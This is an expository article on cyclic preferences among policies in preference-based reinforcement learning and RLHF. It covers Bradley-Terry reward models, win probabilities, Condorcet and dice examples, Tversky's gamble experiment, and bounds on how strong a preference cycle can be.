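# Intransitive preferences over policies and the choice of winner concept

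## Judging policies by comparing what they produce

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as the program that steers a robot or a language model that picks the words of a reply. People often cannot score what a policy produces, but they can watch two runs, or read two replies, and say which they prefer. These comparisons may form a cycle in which policy A is preferred to B more than half the time, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are intransitive, and they leave it unclear which policy is best. A winner concept is a definition of "best" based on the pairwise results.

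Voting theorists have long studied the same problem with candidates in place of policies. The problem entered machine learning through preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to behave from comparisons instead of numerical scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces that field to two independent 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. The best-known method to grow out of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to bring large language models' replies closer to what people want.

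### Policies, trajectories and comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes an agent that observes its state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Running the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted. For a language model that answers a single question, the trajectory is the response.

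The same policy produces different trajectories on different runs, because the environment is partly random and the policy may be random too. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing the probability distributions over trajectories that they produce, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

Policies are usually compared by their average returns, but somebody first has to invent the rewards. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) cite a medical treatment study that set the reward for a patient's death at −60 as an example of how arbitrary such figures can be. They also use the example of football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much.

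Comparisons avoid the need for such figures. Most commonly, a rater sees two trajectories and picks one. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simplest version of this protocol. The learner draws one trajectory from each of two policies and receives a single label marking which one was preferred. The probability of each label depends on the pair.

A rater can also compare two actions in the same state, as chess annotators do when they mark one move as a blunder and an alternative as merely dubious. Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that judging a move differs from judging a position, since an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and still leave a poor position. Comparing actions is also hard because the rater must foresee where each one leads, as the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Fürnkranz and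 colleagues avoid this difficulty by simulation. From a given state, they try each of the two actions, follow the current policy to the end, and compare the resulting trajectories. These comparisons rank the actions in each state, and a new policy picks the top-ranked one. The evidence therefore still comes from whole runs. In other applications, the comparison is local. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a recommendation page, where a user chooses between two displayed items and the pair on display can affect what the user does next.

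### Fitting a reward and taking the mean

Suppose a designer has a pile of trajectory comparisons and wants a verdict on policies. The value-based route turns the comparisons back into numbers. It needs an assumption about how raters choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each trajectory τ has a reward R(τ), and the chance that a rater prefers τ₁ to τ₂ depends only on the difference:

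P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The designer then builds a reward model by finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) describes how to do this by minimizing the sum of the negative log probabilities that the formula gives to those choices. A policy's value is the average reward over its trajectories, and the best policy has the highest value.

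Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the standard treatment of policies as two steps, the first of which reduces each trajectory to a number and the second of which reduces each distribution of numbers to its mean. There are good practical reasons to accept both. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the designer can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and then use it to score any number of trajectories that no human has looked at.

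The Bradley-Terry model makes a rigid assumption, which Zhang and Ranganath (2025) illustrate with a small calculation in *Preference learning made easy*. If raters prefer the first of three responses to the second with probability 0.6, and the second to the third with probability 0.7, the model fixes the probability that they prefer the first to the third at about 0.778. (The odds multiply, so 1.5 times 2.33 gives odds of 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.778.) If the true probability were 0.65, the three responses would still have a consistent order, but no set of Bradley-Terry rewards would reproduce all three probabilities.

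### Keeping the comparisons

The relational route does without the reward. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a preference relation over histories, which is their word for trajectories, and ask how to "lift" it to a relation over policies. Their answer is to run both policies independently and see which one tends to produce the preferred history. Write p(τ, τ′) for the probability that a rater prefers τ to τ′, with a tie counting as half. The win probability of policy A against policy B is then

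P(A, B) = the average of p(τ, τ′) over independent random trajectories τ from A and τ′ from B

and A beats B if P(A, B) is above one half. Because ties count as half, P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 1. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same definition for language models, with one more average over the prompts that users might send.

Estimating a win probability doesn't require a model of the rater. Busa-Fekete and colleagues run each policy n times, compare every run of one with every run of the other, and use the share of wins as the estimate. The chance that this estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so 200 runs of each policy put it within 0.1 of the truth with a probability of at least 96%. That takes 40,000 comparisons, which is too many for a human rater, though not for a computer. But the same bound holds if each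 run is used in only one comparison, which takes 200 comparisons of independent pairs.

Zhang and Ranganath give a principled argument for scoring policies by win probability. They consider scores that depend only on comparison data and require them to meet two conditions. First, if the policy and its opponent each produce only one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the policy's response. Second, if responses, prompts or opponents come in a mixture, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that any score meeting both conditions applies some increasing function h to the preference probability for each pair of responses, then averages over the policy's responses, the opponent's responses and the prompts. If h leaves the probabilities unchanged, the score is the win probability.

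The theorem leaves the choice of h open, so it can still allow policies to be compared by reward. Suppose that h is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The log-odds of a preference are then the difference between two rewards, and the score is the policy's average reward minus its opponent's, so expected reward also passes the test. In that case, the two routes differ in that the relational route averages probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, while the value-based route averages log-odds, which are unbounded.

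### A policy that wins more often and does far worse

Suppose a steady policy returns 3 on every run, and a gamble returns 4 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. A rater who compares one run from each and always prefers the higher return will choose the gamble's run 60% of the time. The gamble therefore beats the steady policy, even though its expected return is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 100 = −37.6 and the steady policy's is 3.

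Win probability is the wrong thing to maximize when the size of a loss matters, because a comparison records which run was better but not by how much. A defeat by 103 points counts no more against the gamble than a defeat by 1 point would. No doctor would choose a drug that works slightly better than the old one for six patients in ten if it kills the other four.

This case does not show that the value-based route gets the right answer from comparisons alone, because the example supplied the figure of −100. A designer who saw only this flawless rater's answers would learn the order of the three outcomes but not the distances between them, and the choice of policy depends on those distances. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1 for the disaster, the steady result and the good result agree with every answer, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 10. With the first set, the gamble is worth 0.66 and loses to the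 steady policy's 1. With the second, it is worth 6 and wins easily.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the spacing between outcomes from how often raters disagree or change their minds. The closer two outcomes are, the more evenly raters split between them. Suppose raters follow the model with the returns as rewards. They now prefer a 4 to a 3 only 73% of the time, so the gamble's win probability drops to 0.6 × 0.73, or about 0.44, and both routes favour the steady policy. But if the gamble's good outcome rises from 4 to 6, raters prefer it to a 3 about 95% of the time. The win probability climbs back to 0.57, while the expected return is still only −36.4. The two routes can therefore disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true.

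Munos and colleagues give a milder example of the same effect. Three responses have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. One policy gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, for an average reward of about 0.73. Another policy always gives the third, for a reward of about 0.69. The first policy has the higher expected reward, but the second is preferred to it with probability 50/99, slightly more than half.

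This example has limited reach because the disagreement depends on restricting the available policies. A designer free to choose any policy would always give the response worth log 9, which is best by either standard. Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption and when any policy is allowed, the policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes the win probability against every opponent. Munos and colleagues get the two standards to disagree by requiring a policy that gives the log 9 response to give the response worth 0 twice as often. Such restrictions are fairly common, however. In the gamble, the environment imposes one, since no available policy collects the good outcome without the risk. In language-model training, developers usually penalize a policy for straying far from the model they started with, and Munos and colleagues note that a strong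 penalty has much the same effect as their restriction.

If returns follow normal distributions, the policy with the higher mean also wins more than half the time, because the distributions are symmetric. Busa-Fekete and colleagues rely on this when they test their method against one based on means. The rankings by mean and by win rate can disagree only if a distribution is lopsided, like that of the gamble, whose disasters can be rare or fairly common.

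*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the reward-model pipeline's optimization of a reward score, instead of the win probability against other policies, as a core limitation. This criticism is fair if the goal is to win comparisons, but the gamble shows that the goal can be different.

One could also refuse to choose between the routes. Fürnkranz and colleagues rank one policy above another only if it dominates, meaning that for every trajectory, it is at least as likely as the other policy to produce that trajectory or a better one. Under suitable technical conditions, this relation has no cycles, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including this one. The gamble is more likely to return at least 4 and the steady policy is more likely to return at least 3, so neither dominates.

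### Five raters and three policies

Judging policies by comparing their responses has its own difficulty, as a small example shows. Policies A, B and C each give one fixed response to a single prompt. Five raters rank the three responses from best to worst. Two rank them A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

With fixed responses, the probability that one policy beats another is the share of raters who prefer it. Four of the five raters rank A above B, so A beats B with probability 0.8. Three rank B above C and three rank C above A, so B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. Each rater has a consistent order, so the cycle comes only from pooling the five rankings.

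The full set of win probabilities forms the preference matrix. Margins are often easier to work with. The margin of A over B is 2P(A, B) − 1, which ranges from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory, with 0 for an even match. Some papers, including *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026), use P(A, B) − 1/2 instead, which halves every margin but keeps its sign. Each cell in the table gives the row policy's win probability against the column policy, with the margin in brackets.

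| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 (0) | 0.8 (+0.6) | 0.4 (−0.2) |
| **B** | 0.2 (−0.6) | 0.5 (0) | 0.6 (+0.2) |
| **C** | 0.6 (+0.2) | 0.4 (−0.2) | 0.5 (0) |

Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes this as an identity in which the matrix plus its transpose equals a matrix of ones. The three margins around the circle, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, therefore determine the whole table.

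Every policy here beats one rival and loses to the other. A wins by the largest margin, but most raters prefer C to A, most prefer B to C, and most prefer A to B. Voting and game theorists have proposed several definitions of a winner for such tables, including the Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners. Each is meant to identify the best policy from the pairwise results alone.

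## How win probabilities between policies form a cycle

Disagreement between raters caused the cycle in the last example, but policies can also cycle when everyone agrees about every outcome, when the policies answer several prompts, or when a single rater makes all the comparisons. Some of these causes can produce much stronger cycles than others.

### Random outcomes that everyone ranks alike

Munos and colleagues adapt an example from a classic dice puzzle. Every run of a policy ends in an outcome numbered from 1 to 9, and everyone prefers higher numbers. Policy X produces 2, 4 or 9, policy Y produces 1, 6 or 8, and policy Z produces 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. A comparison draws one outcome from each of two policies, which gives nine equally likely pairings. Ties never occur, because no two policies share a number.

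| Policies | Pairings that the first policy wins | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| Y against Z | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| Z against X | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

Die X beats die Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a probability of about 0.56. The player who chooses a die second has the advantage, because for every die there is another that beats it more than half the time.

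The cycle arises because a policy's win probability depends on how its outcomes rank against its opponent's. X has one outcome that beats everything and two poor ones. Against Y, the poor outcomes win two pairings because Y sometimes produces a 1. Against Z, they win only one because Z never produces less than 3, so X's total drops from five winning pairings to four.

If the outcome numbers are also the rewards, all three policies have an average reward of 5. Changing X's 9 to a 12 would give X the highest average without changing the result of any comparison. Whatever rewards a designer assigns, the policies can be ranked or tied by average reward, but their win probabilities still form a cycle. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model with widely spaced rewards produce nearly the same cycle.

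A cycle requires at least two of the three policies to be random. Suppose that X and Y each had one fixed outcome and that X's was higher. For Y to beat Z and Z to beat X, Z would have to fall below Y's outcome more than half the time and also rise above X's more than half the time, which is impossible. Even when all three policies are random, a cycle may be impossible. If their returns are normally distributed, for example, the policy with the higher mean in each pair wins more than half the time, so the win probabilities follow the order of the means.

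### Raters who disagree

The next table shows which of the five raters make up each majority in the earlier example.

| Raters | Ranking | A above B | B above C | C above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| One | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Two | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Raters in favour | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A person with a consistent ranking who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group may not, because the majority that prefers A to B and the majority that prefers B to C can consist of different people. Here, only two raters belong to both majorities, so only they must rank A above C. The other three all prefer C to A.

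A large enough overlap between majorities makes a cycle impossible. If a share p of raters prefers A to B and a share q prefers B to C, at least p + q − 1 of them hold both preferences and so prefer A to C. In the example, this minimum is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which equals A's win probability against C. If p + q exceeds 1.5, the overlap is itself a majority and A must beat C. A cycle among three fixed responses is therefore impossible if two of the majorities each exceed 75%.

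This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the late eighteenth century. In its simplest version, three equal groups of voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

Munos and colleagues build the same paradox by treating the dice numbers as scores that three raters give to three responses. The first rater gives 2, 1 and 3, the second gives 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives 9, 8 and 7. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The probability was only 5/9 with dice because a comparison could pair any outcome of one policy with any outcome of the other. With raters, both scores in a comparison come from the same person, so only three of the nine pairings can occur, and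 the winning response has the higher score in two of them.

A cycle can form even if the raters don't have strong views about every pair. In another example from Munos and colleagues, each of three equally large groups cares about only one pair of responses and chooses at random in the other two pairs. One group prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. The preferred response in each pair wins with a probability of 2/3, because one group always chooses it and the other two groups choose it half the time.

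Raters can disagree without creating a cycle. Suppose three replies differ only in length, and each rater likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal length. Nobody ranks the medium reply last, so anyone who prefers the short reply to the medium one must rank them short, medium, long. If those raters are a majority, the short reply also beats the long one, which rules out a cycle where short beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short. The same argument rules out the opposite cycle. But in the five-rater example, every response is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the responses along a single line can explain the raters' preferences in this way.

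### Prompts that call for different answers

A single rater with a consistent ranking for each prompt can also produce a cycle if the rankings differ between prompts. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) study a system that observes a context, chooses two actions and learns which one wins. In web search, the context might describe the user and the query, and the actions might be two ways of ordering the results. The system picks its policy from a fixed collection, such as a set of decision trees. One policy's margin over another is the margin between their chosen actions, averaged over contexts.

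Suppose there are three equally likely prompts and three responses, a, b and c. The rater ranks them a, b, c for prompt 1; b, c, a for prompt 2; and c, a, b for prompt 3. Three policies ignore the prompt and always give a, b and c respectively. A fourth gives the rater's top-ranked response to each prompt. In the table, a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half.

| Policies | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Win probability |
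|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a, against always b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always b, against always c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always c, against always a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Best response, against always a | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Best response, against always b | 1 | ½ | 1 | 5/6 |
| Best response, against always c | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5/6 |

The three policies that ignore the prompt form a cycle, and the policy that responds to it beats them all. Its win probability is 5/6 rather than 1 because it ties whenever its opponent gives the best response. The other three still form a cycle, but this no longer affects the choice of winner.

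Whether these comparisons produce a winner therefore depends on which policies are available. A company that wants one style for all its replies limits itself to policies like the first three, and a model too small to tell the prompts apart is limited in much the same way. A policy with only partial information about the prompt can still beat all three. For example, a policy that recognizes only prompt 1, and gives response a there and c everywhere else, beats "always a" with probability 5/6 and each of the other two fixed policies with probability 2/3.

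Better use of the context helps only if some response beats the rest in each context. If raters disagree in a cycle about the responses to a single prompt, even a policy that makes full use of the prompt has to choose among responses that each lose to another. Dudík and colleagues note that a population of users can have cyclic preferences even if each user's preferences are consistent, but their contexts can include information about the user. In the five-rater example, the raters' disagreement produces a cycle when the policy can't identify the rater, but a policy that recognized each rater and gave that person's favourite response would beat A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8.

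### One rater who uses different criteria

In all these cases, the rater has a consistent ranking of the outcomes for any one prompt. A cycle can also appear in one person's judgements of three fixed responses. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported circular preferences and proposed a theory that predicts them when people judge by many criteria.

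A rater's preferences among three replies can form a cycle when the replies are judged on three criteria. From best to worst, the replies rank a, b, c for accuracy; b, c, a for clarity; and c, a, b for brevity. A rater who chooses whichever reply is better on more criteria will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, by two criteria to one each time. The criteria act like the three groups of voters in the Condorcet paradox, except that the rater combines them before answering, so each preference is certain. A rater who instead picked one criterion at random for each comparison would make each of these choices with probability two thirds.

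*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a cycle that needs only two criteria. An employer considers intelligence much more important than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore picks the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants have scores of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence because their scores differ by 4 points.

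Tversky calls this pattern a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one criterion takes priority, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" refers to the threshold below which differences don't count. A person comparing language-model replies could use the same rule, with accuracy as the main criterion and style as the tiebreaker. Each decision seems sensible on its own, but two differences in accuracy that are too small to count can add up to one that is large enough to count.

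To see whether people really choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles in which the prize falls slightly as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected people to overlook small differences between neighbouring discs and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose the gamble with the better chance of winning. He tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and invited back the eight whose choices roughly fitted this pattern. Over the next five weeks, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles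 mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

Tversky tested whether each student's majority choices formed a cycle. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time, the same standard as "beats" for policies. Six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant at the 5% level for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

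Other evidence supports the threshold explanation. One student told Tversky that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Tversky also tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students in a single session. With the original gambles, 13 students showed the cyclic pattern. The number fell to six when he made the differences in probability larger, and so harder to ignore, and to eight when he made the differences in prize smaller, and so less tempting. The numbers are small, and each student made only three choices per pair, but both changes had the effect expected if the explanation is right.

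The experiment shows how to produce cycles but doesn't measure how common they are, because Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to produce them. He lists May's study among several earlier ones that found no significant violation of transitivity by the majority-choice standard. Even the results from his selected students are disputed. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences.

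### How strong a cycle can be

A cycle's strength is its smallest win probability, which is 0.6 for the five raters. In *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, Usiskin (1964) worked out how large this smallest probability can be.

If every rater has a consistent ranking, the limit for three policies is 2/3. Consider the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". Any ranking can make two of them true, but never all three. When the shares of raters who agree with each statement are added up, the total therefore can't exceed 2:

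P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2

Three numbers that add up to at most 2 cannot all be greater than 2/3. With the three equal groups in the Condorcet paradox, each win probability in the cycle is exactly 2/3. The five raters' win probabilities also add up to 2 (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6), but because the raters are split unevenly, the smallest is only 0.6.

The same inequality holds for random policies and many prompts. Suppose we draw a prompt and a rater at random, then one trajectory from each of the three policies. The rater's ranking of those trajectories can agree with at most two of the statements, and averaging over all the draws gives the same bound. The bound also holds with ties, as long as each counts as half. Combining random outcomes, disagreement and varied prompts therefore can't raise all three win probabilities above 2/3.

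Random outcomes under one agreed ordering have a lower limit of about 0.618. The reason is easiest to see when one of the policies always produces the same outcome. Call it S, and suppose that S beats B, B beats C and C beats S, each with probability at least p. B's outcome must then fall below S's with probability at least p, and C's outcome must rise above S's with probability at least p. Because the policies run independently, both things happen together with probability at least p². Whenever they do, C's outcome is better than B's, so B's win probability against C is at most 1 − p². But B has to beat C with probability at least p, which means that

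p ≤ 1 − p²

The largest value that satisfies this is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is 1 divided by the golden ratio. Stanisław Trybuła studied this three-way problem in 1961. Usiskin gives the same limit for any three independent random outcomes, so making S random as well doesn't allow a stronger cycle.

A small example reaches the limit. S always produces 2. B produces 4 with probability 0.382 and 1 otherwise, and C produces 3 with probability 0.618 and 0 otherwise. S beats B when B produces 1, and C beats S when C produces 3, each with probability 0.618. B beats C when B produces 4, or when B produces 1 and C produces 0, with a total probability of 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382, which is also 0.618.

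In a longer cycle, each policy can beat the next with a higher probability. A consistent ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the n pairwise preferences in a cycle of n policies, so if every rater has a consistent ranking, the win probabilities can't all exceed (n − 1)/n. Usiskin also calculated the limits for independent random outcomes.

| Policies in the cycle | Independent outcomes, one agreed ordering | Any mixture of consistent rankings |
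|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.900 |
| Limit as the number grows | 0.750 | 1 |

The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that reach the limit of 2/3 for four independent policies. The first die has faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0; the second has 3 on every face; the third has 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2; and the fourth has 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and the fourth beats the first with the same probability.

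With many policies, a cycle can thus contain very lopsided results even if every rater is consistent. With three policies, the win probabilities in a cycle can all exceed 2/3 only if some raters have cyclic preferences over single outcomes, like the employer's. Such a rater can agree with all three statements at once, which raises the maximum sum of the probabilities from 2 to 3. If three fixed responses beat each other in a cycle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 2.4. This sum is an average over raters, to which consistent raters contribute at most 2 and cyclic raters at most 3, so at least 40% of the raters must have cyclic preferences, provided that each rater's answers don't vary.

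The cause of a cycle cannot be determined from win probabilities that sum to 2 or less. For any three win probabilities that sum to between 1 and 2, some population of consistent raters would produce exactly those numbers, but so might a smaller number of cyclic raters mixed with others. The same ambiguity affects experiments on one person. Someone whose ranking switches from day to day between a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b will show a cycle in their majority choices without having a cyclic preference on any day, contrary to Tversky's argument that inconsistency alone cannot explain such a cycle.

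If a person's ranking of Tversky's five gambles changes in this way, the sum cannot exceed 4. The student described above has a sum of 4.10, and two others have sums of 4.25. With 20 choices per pair, each sum exceeds 4 by less than two standard errors, so a changing but consistent ranking could still explain any one of them.

The limits also assume that the same population of raters judges every pair. Suppose people who rank the policies A, B, C compare only A with B, people who rank them B, C, A compare only B with C, and people who rank them C, A, B compare only C with A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 1, although every rater is consistent. Assigning raters and prompts to pairs at random prevents this, apart from sampling error.

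## What a cycle rules out and what it leaves possible

It would be convenient to give each policy a single score, u, such that A beats B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). If the policies form a cycle, no such score exists:

1. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that u has this property.
2. Then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).
3. Together these give u(A) > u(A), which is impossible.

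Every ranking of the three policies contradicts at least one of the three results. The same argument applies to longer cycles and to any way of calculating u, from a simple average to a large neural network.

The proof is about scores for policies. It leaves open whether trajectories have rewards, because a policy can produce many different trajectories and the cycle may appear only after averaging over them.

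### A cycle among policies whose outcomes have rewards

In the earlier dice example, policy X produces 2, 4 or 9, Y produces 1, 6 or 8, and Z produces 3, 5 or 7. Suppose the reward equals the number and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each cell in the table gives the probability that a rater prefers X's outcome to Y's.

| | Y produces 1 | Y produces 6 | Y produces 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
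| **X produces 2** | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| **X produces 4** | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| **X produces 9** | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.731 |

The nine cells are equally likely and add up to 4.525, so X beats Y with probability 0.503. The same calculation shows that Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.530. The policies form a cycle, even though every outcome has a true reward and all three policies have an expected reward of 5.

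Changing X's 9 to a 12 gives X the highest expected reward but doesn't remove the cycle. X still loses to Z, which wins with probability 0.515.

The spacing of the rewards does affect whether there is a cycle. In the original example, multiplying every reward by 0.9 makes the raters slightly less decisive, and X's win probability against Y falls from 0.503 to 0.499. Y now beats both other policies, so the cycle is gone, though the expected rewards are still equal.

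If raters always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, the spacing between rewards no longer affects their choices. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a cycle of this kind to show that comparisons may not single out one best policy even when hidden rewards exist.

A cycle among single trajectories rules out more. In the five-rater example, each policy always gives the same response, so the three-line proof applies to the responses themselves. No reward can reproduce those majorities under the Bradley-Terry model or any other rule by which raters usually choose the response with the higher reward.

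### When win probability follows expected reward

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in reward into a probability through an S-shaped curve, known as a link function. If the link is a straight line instead, cycles among policies disappear. Suppose that for some positive constant c,

p(τ, τ′) = 1/2 + c (R(τ) − R(τ′))

Averaging over independent trajectories τ from A and τ′ from B gives

P(A, B) = 1/2 + c (expected reward of A − expected reward of B)

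A therefore beats B exactly when A has the higher expected reward. Averaging the rewards before converting them to a probability gives the same result as converting first if the conversion follows a straight line, but not if it follows an S-shaped curve.

Under a linear link, the three dice policies each have a win probability of one half against the others. The link also reverses the earlier result for the gamble, which returned 4 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. With c set to 1/208, the largest value that keeps every probability between 0 and 1, the gamble's win probability against a steady return of 3 falls from 0.6 to about 0.30.

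However, this requires raters to behave oddly. They must prefer a return of 4 to a return of 3 only 50.5% of the time, because they can have strong preferences only in comparisons with the disaster. The wider the range of rewards, the closer to 50% the ordinary comparisons have to be.

Among links that depend only on the difference in reward, only a linear one works for every possible policy. Let m(d) be the margin that a reward lead of d produces. Compare a sure reward of y with a policy that gives y + a with probability b/(a + b) and y − b with probability a/(a + b). Their expected rewards are equal, so the two must tie, which requires b × m(a) = a × m(b). This makes the ratio m(a)/a the same for every lead a, so m is a straight line.

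Xu and colleagues assume that if one policy's expected reward is higher than another's by d, its win probability exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of d, whatever the link. The policy with the highest expected reward then beats all the others. They show that a linear link for trajectories guarantees their assumption, and they note that the Bradley-Terry model does too, by which they mean the model applied directly to the values of policies. The dice example shows that applying it to trajectories is not enough.

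Their other sufficient condition is a deterministic environment with raters who favour the higher reward with the same fixed probability in every comparison. A deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory, so comparing two such policies means comparing their rewards. Random policies can still form a cycle. For example, if an environment has nine buttons, each of which always produces one number from 1 to 9, policies that press buttons at random can reproduce all three dice.

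In such an environment, a cycle no longer prevents the designer from finding a best policy. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that if trajectories have rewards and the environment is deterministic, the policy with the highest expected reward is also a von Neumann winner, meaning that no policy beats it. This is because some policy can produce the highest-reward trajectory every time, for example by always pressing button 9. X, Y and Z still beat each other in a cycle, but all three lose to this policy. If the environment picks the number at random, no policy can guarantee a 9.

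### When comparisons don't reveal the rewards

Even if rewards exist, comparisons may not be enough to determine them. For example, suppose raters prefer a good response to a fair one with probability 0.6, a fair one to a poor one with probability 0.7, and a good one to a poor one with probability 0.778. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the poor, fair and good responses have rewards of 0, 0.85 and 1.25. A different increasing link could produce the same three probabilities from rewards of 0, 1 and 1.9. Wang and colleagues prove that when the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even if there are only two candidate links.

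Under the first set of rewards, a policy that gives the good response 60% of the time and the poor one otherwise has an expected reward of 0.75, which is worse than always giving the fair response. Under the second set, its expected reward is 1.14, which is better. More comparisons of these three responses would not settle which of the two policies is better.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if raters always choose the higher reward, as the flawless rater who judged the gamble did. The paper's positive results require a known link function whose slope never falls below some positive number. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition when rewards are bounded.

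Under that condition, they can recover rewards closely enough to use ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the method checks whether these functions roughly agree on it. If they don't, raters repeatedly compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and the method converts the share of wins into a difference in reward. The number of questions for raters depends on how complicated the reward function is and does not grow with the number of trajectories the learning algorithm needs. The method looks for the highest expected reward, so cycles among policies do not affect it.

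### Degrees of transitivity

Three conditions, each stricter than the one before, describe how regular a set of win probabilities is.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, so is P(A, C) |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | In the same case, P(A, C) is at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C) |
| Linear stochastic transitivity | P(A, B) = F(u(A) − u(B)) for every pair, with one score u and one increasing function F |

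Despite its name, the last condition allows F to be nonlinear. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which F is the logistic function.

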